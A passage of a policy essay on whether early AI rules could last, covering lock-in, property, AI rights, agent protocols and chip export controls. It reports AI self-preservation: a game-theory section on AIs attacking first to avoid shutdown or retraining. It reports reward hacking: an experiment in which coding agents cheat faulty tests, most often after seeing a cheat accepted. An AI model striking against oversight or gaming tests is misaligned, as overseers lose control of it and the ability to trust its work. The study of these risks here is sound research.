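2. Give that AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or all military and police AI might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building AI that doesn't, and consult the AGI when a case is unclear.
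3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working copies still have the same goals after everything they have learned.

No human institution can do the last of these. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

The working copies might drift because an AGI's values could be mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving hard questions to freshly reset copies, or letting many copies with different experiences vote. Suppose each of 11 copies has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a question because its values have drifted. If they drift independently, the majority will be wrong only about once in 3,400 questions. But if the same misleading experience makes them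 all drift the same way, the vote is no more reliable than a single copy.

All of this requires solving the alignment problem, which means finding a reliable way to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could with enough time and effort, but they don't predict that this will happen. They think misaligned AI could end up ruling the world if companies keep building more capable systems without a solution.

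They also assume that one institution has uncontested economic and military dominance, at least for a while. It could then afford enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Even if all of this works, it gives no reason to expect rules written in the 2020s to last. The dominant power would choose which constitution to make permanent, and it could choose a new one. An earlier rule would last only if the winner still believed in it, or if the rule had helped decide who won. MacAskill's example depends on both. The values of the American founders could last for an extremely long time if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and then builds AI-run institutions around those values.

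### Why history might stop changing

An obvious objection is that people have always expected their empires and religions to last, and nearly all of them have been wrong. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is wildly unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. The analogy shows only that constant change can come to an end. His better argument is that AI could remove the specific causes of past change:

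| What has upset past regimes | How advanced AI might remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds need not die, and medicine might stop ageing |
| Successors have different values | Rulers could design their successors' values |
| Inventions create new elites | Inventions become rarer once people have discovered most of what is possible |
| Leaders make mistakes | AI advisers predict events much better |
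| Subjects rebel | Those in power can monitor people, or design AI subjects who approve of the regime |
| Rivals invade | A single world power has no rivals |

To illustrate the first two, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have made a digital copy of himself and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with more copies.

Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise without anyone trying very hard if people stopped dying, major inventions stopped, and AI systems were equally good at pursuing any goal, so that no set of values had a competitive advantage.

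But the causes of change would not all disappear at once. Technological change would be at its fastest during an intelligence explosion, shortly before it slowed down. A rule made in 2026 would have to survive that period to benefit from the stability afterwards. MacAskill himself expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by only about a third this century.

### Ten years, then twenty

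A government that starts with only temporary power might keep it permanently by using each period in office to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it can continue indefinitely depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time.

Suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of surviving its first ten years, then a 90 percent chance of surviving the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. It has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten such periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. But since the risk in each period never falls, it is certain to lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the government has an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

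The second pattern has been rare, partly because each succession brought a new risk. An intelligence explosion would give governments the means and a respectable reason to try. For example, they might introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from using AI to design a plague, then find it just as useful against the opposition. Forethought also notes that longer lives would make power more valuable, since a ruler could enjoy it for centuries.

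An emergency measure could therefore matter more than an agreement meant to last forever. If a law put every large data centre under one government office for five years, the officials might use those years to make sure the law never expired.

### The first share of space

Early arrangements could also become permanent without an enforcer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easy to defend. If they are, owners might trade or give away their systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

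The rule for the first allocation would then be one of the most important ever made. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A more principled plan could also go badly if its principles were wrong.

MacAskill thinks this could come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. But one minute of that output equals nearly 40 million years of humanity's current energy use, so somebody would first have to build a huge industry in space.

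Defenders are also far from certain to have the advantage. Castles and trenches gave them one until attackers found ways to overcome them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adds that distance makes it hard to punish an aggressor afterwards. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The essay's title suggests putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe as a remedy. People would have to agree on the rules before launch, while they were all still within reach of one another.

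The Outer Space Treaty already forbids countries from claiming territory in space. But if one country could launch long before any other, the rest would have few ways to make it comply.

### When nobody can punish a breach

That problem is much more general. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would win any conflict and lose little by fighting. The earlier reasoning about credible promises then implies that it would keep an old agreement only if it wanted to.

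The same could happen inside a country. A president who ignores the constitution still needs soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, who can refuse to help. If AI did those jobs and obeyed the president, people's refusal would no longer matter, and the constitution could fail to restrain the president even if its text stayed the same.

People don't always suffer when the powerful stop needing them. In the American South, mechanical cotton pickers gave planters less reason to keep Black workers poor and unfree. But those workers could also leave for jobs in the North, and they had allies in Congress. If AI could do every job, workers couldn't move to places where employers still needed human labour.

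The two answers mostly differ on whether AI will do what its controllers want, and whether one party will get far ahead of everyone else:

| | AI does what its controllers want | AI pursues goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| One party dominates | The winner can make its chosen rules permanent and drop the rest | Human rules last only if the dominant AI wants them |
| Power stays divided | Rivals can use AI to enforce agreements, and early shares may last | Human rules last if AIs gain more from keeping them than from breaking them |

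### The dispute over property

Ownership is a useful test case because it is one of the oldest institutions and would decide who gets the proceeds of AI. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, sets out an argument that people's shares of wealth could become fixed. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can become rich by working. Everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, so everyone earns the same return. If one person starts with $1 million and another with $1,000, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold, they end up with $1 billion and $1 million, and the second person still has a thousandth of what the first has. On this argument, people's wealth just before the change would determine their share indefinitely.

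The argument leaves out spending and taxes. It also assumes that property survives. Lermen (2026) finds that assumption absurd in *On Owning Galaxies*, a response to people who expect shares in AI companies to be exchangeable for moons and galaxies one day. He argues that property rights are "entries in government databases" that last only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. He doubts that a chief executive with a personally loyal superintelligence would step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

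Lermen thinks property would fail in the other cases too. A misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to hand the universe to humans. Even if it respected the letter of the law, it could trick people into signing everything away. An AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

Alexander replied that property might survive, though he agreed this was far from obvious. Companies might align future AI roughly as they now try to, by having it follow a written specification that tells it to serve users, obey the law and defer to some corporate board. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite that document for his own benefit would need help from the people who train the AI, and would have to hide the change from shareholders, rivals and the government. There might be little time to change this approach to alignment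 before superintelligence arrived. Policymakers would ask their AI for advice, and later governments would develop out of the present one. Alexander thinks this could happen partly because the people running AI companies and governments are rich and want to preserve the current order, and partly because "nobody has time to change it".

Speed probably both protects early arrangements and threatens them. A revolution takes time to organise, but so do a board meeting, a lawsuit and an impeachment, and someone who already controls the AI needs less time to act than the people trying to stop them.

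Other readers objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't fully absorbed their specifications. They also pointed out that Stalin gained control by appointing loyal people to key posts, and that a chief executive has similar powers of appointment. Alexander answered that several groups of OpenAI's safety researchers had quit, criticised its chief executive and founded competitors, which suggests they were not obedient. Those departures are decent evidence against a secret plot by one person, but much weaker evidence against a whole company, or a company and its government, acting together in their own interest.

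Property might also survive without bringing much power. Alexander pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. In one version, a committee of officials and technology executives controls the AI. Wealth still exists, but one reader saw the committee as a new ruling class that had displaced the shareholders, much as industrialists once displaced landed aristocrats. *Dos Capital* also notes that calls for heavy wealth taxes to prevent permanent inequality are odd, because a government's ability to impose such taxes is a reason to doubt that property is permanent.

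### Trade as a reason not to attack

If AIs have goals of their own but are not all-powerful, human rules might still survive because AIs benefit from them. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for this with a series of games. Under current law an AI is property, so its owner can shut it down or retrain it whenever its goals are inconvenient. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect the AI to strike have a reason to shut it down even sooner. These are their illustrative payoffs:

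| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

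Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts can enforce a deal of that size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, each gains 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than it could have won by attacking the other.

That calculation values an exchange in fifty years as much as one today, and discounting later exchanges changes the result a lot. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.0006. With one exchange a day, both sides could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace. With one exchange a year, a side that discounted by just 1 percent would value endless trade at 300, and it would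 attack. The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds aren't estimates, but they show that trade has to be frequent and valuable for peace to hold. Trade also has to last, because an AI that expects to stop needing humans soon has much less to lose.

Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful for longer than most people expect. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even though she could do them faster herself, because the half hour they would take her is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable.

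But this works only if humans don't consume whatever the AI is short of. Humans need energy but not AI chips, so an AI short of energy would prefer to do the maintenance itself and leave humans without energy.

AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) gives another reason for AIs to remain peaceful. Assadi argues that if AIs own property and rely on the property system, robbing humans would undermine a system that is extremely valuable to them. An AI that helped rob humans might also fear being robbed next, for example once newer models had overtaken it.

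Lermen doubts this would protect people, because AIs could respect one another's property and leave humans out. Group B in Weingast's game could likewise choose not to defend group A when the ruler robbed only group A. AIs would defend human property if robbing humans seemed to threaten them too, but they might well see themselves as clearly separate from us.

### Whether law would still matter

Salib and Goldstein also consider whether their proposal would make any difference. Realists would say that only the underlying payoffs matter. Another objection draws on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that people in close-knit communities often settle disputes by informal norms and pay little attention to the law. If peace with AIs is very profitable, the right rules might likewise appear without legislation.

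They answer that humanity doesn't act as one player. A judge who sees the advantages of trading with AIs will still usually apply the law as written, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete model its own bank account unless the law requires it. Legislatures are slow, so the rights could come too late if work on them begins only when they are urgently needed.

They also argue that law could help even if it changed nobody's payoffs. With repeated trade, each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is trading or attacking. If endless trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50 percent likely to trade. If it is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. A public grant of rights could make the peaceful outcome a focal point by showing that humans intend to trade.

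This is a good argument for making some early rules, but it applies only to one stage of AI development. Humans can control a weak AI without giving it rights, and an AI that can easily defeat everyone doesn't need them. Rights matter between those two points, and that stage might be short during an intelligence explosion.

The rights might even shorten it, because an AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair the rights with duties, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. AI companies would probably resist that ban, since many of them want AI to do their research.

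The wording of laws might also survive while AI changed their meaning. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will be subject to the law and will also help write, interpret and administer it. A right to property could stay in the constitution for centuries while AI judges gradually changed who counted as an owner.

### How AI agents treat rules now

Some experimental evidence exists on shared rules among AI agents, although these agents are much less capable than the systems in the arguments above. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions without a leader. In the main experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 if not. Each could remember only its last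 five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

All four models tested, including versions of Llama and Claude, eventually settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Once a group had agreed, it normally stuck to its choice. So far this looks like Arthur's model of competing technologies.

However, some letters won much more often than others, even in groups whose members had shown no preference at the start. The bias came from how the models reacted to their first few successes and failures. Knowing which model the agents used would have helped predict the winner, so the company that trains the agents may have more influence over their conventions than whoever goes first.

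Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival letter. With one model, a single one of these agents in a group of 48 could overturn a weak convention. With another, overturning the stronger convention required 67 percent of the group to be these agents. An established convention among AI agents can therefore be fragile or robust, depending on the model and the convention. However, the letters had no consequences outside the game, and the models are now old.

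Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a rule that agents had a reason to break. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass it and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Before submitting, agents in teams could look at a record of their teammates' work. These results come from several of the experiments:

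| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The written rule was the same every time, but the evidence about whether anyone enforced it varied. Timing also mattered. After an honest agent warned the team about a cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted. The agents were treating the rule as a norm, and the result suggests that the first few enforcement decisions can matter more than the rule's text.

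The bad norm didn't necessarily last. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. This modestly supports resetting AI enforcers to an earlier state. The experiments give less support to majority votes, because agents that can see one another's work don't make independent mistakes.

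The choice of model again mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. He planted the first cheat himself in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. It isn't clear that agents would treat a law or a property right the same way.

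### How long the window might be

All these arguments depend on how much time remains before AI is powerful enough to enforce rules or ignore them. Forecast timelines have become much shorter. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers collectively gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave the same odds for 2030.

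The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, went further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

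Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence.

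If the AI Futures Project is right, a new treaty or regulator would have little time to become established. The arrangements most likely to matter would be those already in place, such as who owns the chips, who can change a model's instructions and which officials can order a shutdown. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, there is time to try out rules and correct them, but also time for companies and professions to build around the early ones, as the view that early choices last predicts.

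The window may also close at different times for different kinds of power. Hospitals, courts and most firms would have to reorganise before AI could run the economy, and that could take decades even with very capable models. A government using AI to break into its rivals' computer systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. It might be able to ignore an agreement on how to divide the economy long before AI had transformed that economy.

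## Protocols for AI agents and control of computing hardware

Whichever forecast of AI progress proves right, companies and governments are already shaping the protocols that connect AI agents to other software and the supply of advanced chips. The United States has more control over that supply than any other country. Protocols and chips differ in the power they give mostly because anyone can copy a protocol for free, while hardly anyone can make an advanced chip.

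### What the protocols specify

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs ingredients. It first has to check the stock, and it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to read the restaurant's inventory system:

1. The agent's software asks the inventory system which tools it offers.
2. The system replies with a list that gives each tool's name, purpose and required inputs.
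3. The AI model picks a tool, such as one that looks up the stock of an ingredient, and fills in the inputs.
4. The software sends the request with proof of permission, and the system returns the answer.

The agent then communicates with suppliers' own agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025. Each supplier's agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. The restaurant's agent reads the cards, requests prices and delivery times, and tracks the order until it is complete. Separate protocols handle checkout and payment.

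MCP and A2A let whoever runs the agent decide which suppliers it considers, which AI model it uses and whether anyone earns a commission on the order.

### How they spread

OpenAI added MCP to its products in stages, from its agent-building kit in March 2025 to ChatGPT's developer mode that September, according to Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. In April 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, put monthly downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 110 million. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put them at more than 400 million in July, so most of the past year's growth came after April. These numbers somewhat exaggerate growth in users, because automated systems often download the same kit every time they rebuild a program.

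IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025. More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), though support can mean little more than lending a logo. In August 2026, A2A also moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation therefore now hosts both of the main agent protocols.

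### Who pays and who decides

The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers. These are the dues for organisations that already belong to its parent, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects:

| Tier | Dues | Role in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A chance to fill one board seat that all Gold members share |
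| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Working groups and committee nominations |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote and no board seat |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that each also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects. Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon. An executive from Shopify holds the Gold seat.

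The limit of eight guaranteed seats matters more than the $350,000 fee, which is trivial for Google, because a ninth company can't get a guaranteed seat at any price. The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members, Gaining Major Financial Services Players* (2026).

But the board doesn't write the protocol. Since July 2025, anyone has been able to propose a change (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but a working group or one of the project's senior engineers, called Core Maintainers, has to sponsor the proposal before it gets a formal review. Under the project's governance rules, the Core Maintainers vote on proposals, but two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. The Lead Maintainers also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Such a change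 needs the Linux Foundation's approval and the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, or six of the current eight if we count the two leads.

Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. Den Delimarsky became the second in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), four months after Anthropic gave the protocol away. Formally, the seats belong to individuals and have no term limit, so if either maintainer moved to Google, that person would keep the veto. For now, Anthropic's employees make the final decisions on a standard that its largest competitors use.

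They can't use that power very freely. If they tried to tilt the protocol towards Anthropic's products, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could copy the specification and continue without them. A similar threat restrained the American government's use of its power over the internet's root zone. The possibility of a rival standard protects large companies much better than it protects users, who can't credibly threaten to start one.

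### Are the decisions closing to users?

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck argue in *Agentic AI* that the foundation resembles the institutions under which users lost their say over ad blocking and spam filtering. The protocol's designers decide what counts as a tool, which data flows need permission and how an agent handles personal information. The meetings and proposals are public, but no organisation has formal standing to speak for users, and people harmed by a change cannot appeal it.

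They also think the companies moved unusually early. Volunteers maintained the main ad-blocking list for five years before the first big industry programme for acceptable ads began, and shared spam blocklists ran for eight years before the main industry forum was founded. The large companies adopted MCP and founded an institution to house it in about thirteen months, before users had organised at all. Regulation is also behind. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention agentic systems, and the technical standards due in 2027 will have to fit around whatever MCP has already settled.

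They get one detail wrong when they write that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals. The maintainers decide, and companies have no reserved seats among them. This doesn't help users much, since two employees of one AI company are a narrower group than a board of nine.

A technical choice can move costs from one group to another. In July 2026 the maintainers began retiring a feature called sampling, which let an outside service borrow the user's AI model for its own work. They promised in Model Context Protocol (2026) to keep it working for at least twelve months. After that, a small service that relied on it may have to pay for a model itself. The decision may still be right on technical grounds, but nobody involved in making it had the job of representing the people who would pay.

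Gamba and his co-authors propose formal standing for users' representatives, a way to challenge decisions that harm users, and records that let outsiders check what an agent did. The foundation has made a small start on participation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, joined in August 2026 as an Associate, so it can take part in discussions but not vote.

Their most important point is that most people use agents that run on an AI company's computers, and that company decides which outside services the agent may contact. Reforming the foundation wouldn't change this. Even if users elected every maintainer and wrote a perfect specification, Anthropic could still refuse to connect Claude to a particular shop, and OpenAI could do the same with ChatGPT. Records and a legal duty to users would help because they would apply to the company running the agent.

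### Google's protocol on Huawei's phones

Open licensing is a good reply to the worry that whoever writes a standard controls it. MCP's open licence lets anyone run, change and redistribute the specification without asking permission, and A2A is open on similar terms. A company can therefore use either protocol without any other connection to the American firms that started them.

Huawei, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions since 2019, designs its own chips and trains its own AI models. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made the A2A protocol the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to work with agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to it so that people can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. Google wrote the protocol and the US government restricts what Huawei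 can buy, but neither can stop A2A from working on a Huawei phone.

Huawei and Lenovo joined the foundation as Gold members in February 2026, and Alibaba followed in August. Membership may give them some influence over the standards, but they can keep using the standards without it.

The Huawei case also shows that an open protocol leaves control with whoever runs the assistant and whoever owns the accounts and data it needs. Huawei decides how its assistant, Celia, works with other companies' apps, and every developer on its platform has to accept that decision. Tencent has leverage too, since an assistant that can't reach WeChat is of limited use in China, and Celia needs two authorisations to use WeChat's functions.

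### Who vouches for an agent?

Agent protocols don't yet have a hub that everyone must use, but a system for identifying agents could create one. A bank that receives a payment request from an unknown agent needs to know whom the agent represents and who will pay if something goes wrong.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems for managing AI agents. Some would tie an agent's actions to an identifiable person or company, or certify facts about the agent. Others would govern how agents interact, or help people detect harm and undo it. Suppose an agent buys 500 concert tickets with a stolen card. An agent ID would let the ticket site trace the purchase to the account behind it, and a rollback system could cancel the sales before the tickets were resold.

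IDs would make agents much easier to hold accountable, but somebody has to issue them. If banks, airlines and tax offices all accepted IDs only from the same three issuers, an agent without one would be shut out of much of the economy, no matter how open the protocols were.

The certificates that websites use to prove their identity are a close precedent. In 2022, sanctions left many Russian websites unable to renew certificates from Western issuers. Russia set up its own issuer, but the major Western browsers didn't recognise it and showed security warnings on sites that used its certificates, even though the web's protocols were still open. A2A has included cryptographically signed agent cards since March 2026, but everyone who receives one still has to decide whose signatures to trust.

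In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. China has a national standard for agent interconnection. Official backing alone may do little to get a protocol adopted. Governments promoted the OSI protocols, but the internet's protocols won. Governments have more influence when they decide which agents can use public services. If tax offices and public hospitals accept only agents with an approved ID, most developers will get one for their agents.

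### Why chips are a stronger chokepoint

Nvidia's chips are much harder for a company to replace than MCP, which it could copy quickly. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Because these firms depend on American technology, American export law can restrict many of their sales to other countries.

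Chips also go out of date, so buyers have to keep buying new ones. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, it was already about 18 months behind the company's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). A government that controls sales gets a new chance to use its leverage with each generation, though it has much less control over chips that have already been exported.

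### The American controls in December 2026

American policy on AI chip exports has changed direction several times. The first major restrictions on sales to China date from 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but nobody enforced it. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption that officials would refuse certain sales to China and introduced case-by-case review. Its conditions included capping shipments to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. The US government also takes 25 percent of the revenue from H200 chips sold to China.

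Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, from a data centre that someone else owns in, say, Malaysia. They could do this even though a company based in China needs a licence for these chips wherever outside the United States it wants to use them, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

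The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes an interim rule that requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and about twenty other places access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives about 15,800 units per chip, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

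The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, regardless of who will use them, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore expand in those five countries more easily than a local one. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent smuggling, but it may be the clearest case so far of an AI rule that shifts future control towards a particular group.

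It is in tension with another American policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications, in the hope that other countries would build on American technology and keep using it. The Commerce Department still says it wants the world to adopt that technology, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. But five governments have just learned that Washington can start requiring permission for their supply, which gives them and others a reason to look for a second supplier.

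### Finding out where a chip is

A licence does little if the chips end up somewhere else. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company buys the chips legally in a third country, relabels them, ships them on and disappears.

One proposed way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the message and reply together travelled at most 1,500 km, so the chip is no more than 750 km away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

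On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its own verification tool (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. The requirement also lets Nvidia monitor where its customers keep their hardware.

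The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called its requirements potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told one of the bill's sponsors, Bill Foster, that the company could comply. Support grew in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. The Senate is considering adding the bill to the annual defence budget law. Leicht's advice to have narrow proposals ready for a crisis looks sound here, since the bill was already eighteen months old when support grew.

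If it passes, the bill would make it possible to locate a chip but not to turn it off. Foster plans to propose a much stronger measure next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. Whoever issued those licences would gain power over chips already in use, including those in allied countries. A future government could use that power for purposes unrelated to smuggling.

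### What could wear the chokepoint down

Better training methods are one threat to this control. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained a leading open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for China. A data centre with 750 H100s, just below the new American threshold, could do that much computing in about five months. The largest models now need far more computing, but the amount needed to match any given model keeps falling.

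Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, and China has a tenth as many advanced chips as the United States. China could then match any American model a little over two years later, or sooner if someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. Common estimates put the best open-weight models three to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

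However, the chips determine how many copies each side can run. If the United States can run 10 million AI workers, China can run only 1 million of the same quality, and publishing the model doesn't change that ratio. Open weights and efficient training therefore weaken control over who can access a given ability. They do much less to equalise how much work each side can do with it, which probably matters more for economic and military power.

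Chips made in China are a more direct threat, because they could close that gap. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their own AI chips after the 2022 bans, and that Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market. Huawei's chips were still slower than Nvidia's but increasingly good enough. American officials came to think that selling China somewhat older chips might slow its chip development, but by then Beijing was less interested. It told some companies that it would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well.

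Control of a chokepoint gives power only over those who still want what it restricts, and each use gives them another reason to seek alternatives. Germany tried to end its dependence on British-controlled telegraph cables, but still hadn't succeeded after fifteen years. Chipmaking may be harder to copy than cable-laying, but China's economy is also much larger relative to its rival's than Germany's was.

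### Comparing the layers

| Layer | Who owns or runs it | Cost of leaving | Is there a node others can't avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | Open to everyone, though Anthropic's employees can veto changes to MCP | High for one small firm, low for several large ones together | No |
| Hosted agents | AI companies and makers of phones and apps | Moderate, and higher once an agent holds years of a user's records and permissions | Only within each company's service |
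| Agent identity | Not yet settled | Potentially very high | Not yet, but a few issuers could become one |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia, its suppliers and the governments that license sales | Years of work and many billions of dollars | Yes, for building and running the largest models |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Low | No |

Controlling chips gives the most power today, but that power hasn't yet been shown to outlast a shift in who is strongest. U.S. export controls have survived a change of president, and Trump has extended some of them after loosening others. However, the United States has been ahead in AI the whole time, so nobody knows how much the controls would matter if it fell behind. MCP has been tested more, since companies far larger than Anthropic adopted it and kept using it, but it gives Anthropic very little control over them.

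An early choice about agent identity could still make a large difference with little effort. If users can move to a new identity issuer and keep their agent's record, and can appeal when an issuer cuts them off, no issuer gains much power over them. Those rights would be far harder to add after banks and governments have built their systems around three issuers, because the issuers would by then have a business to defend.

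## Company charters, terms of use and government orders since 2023

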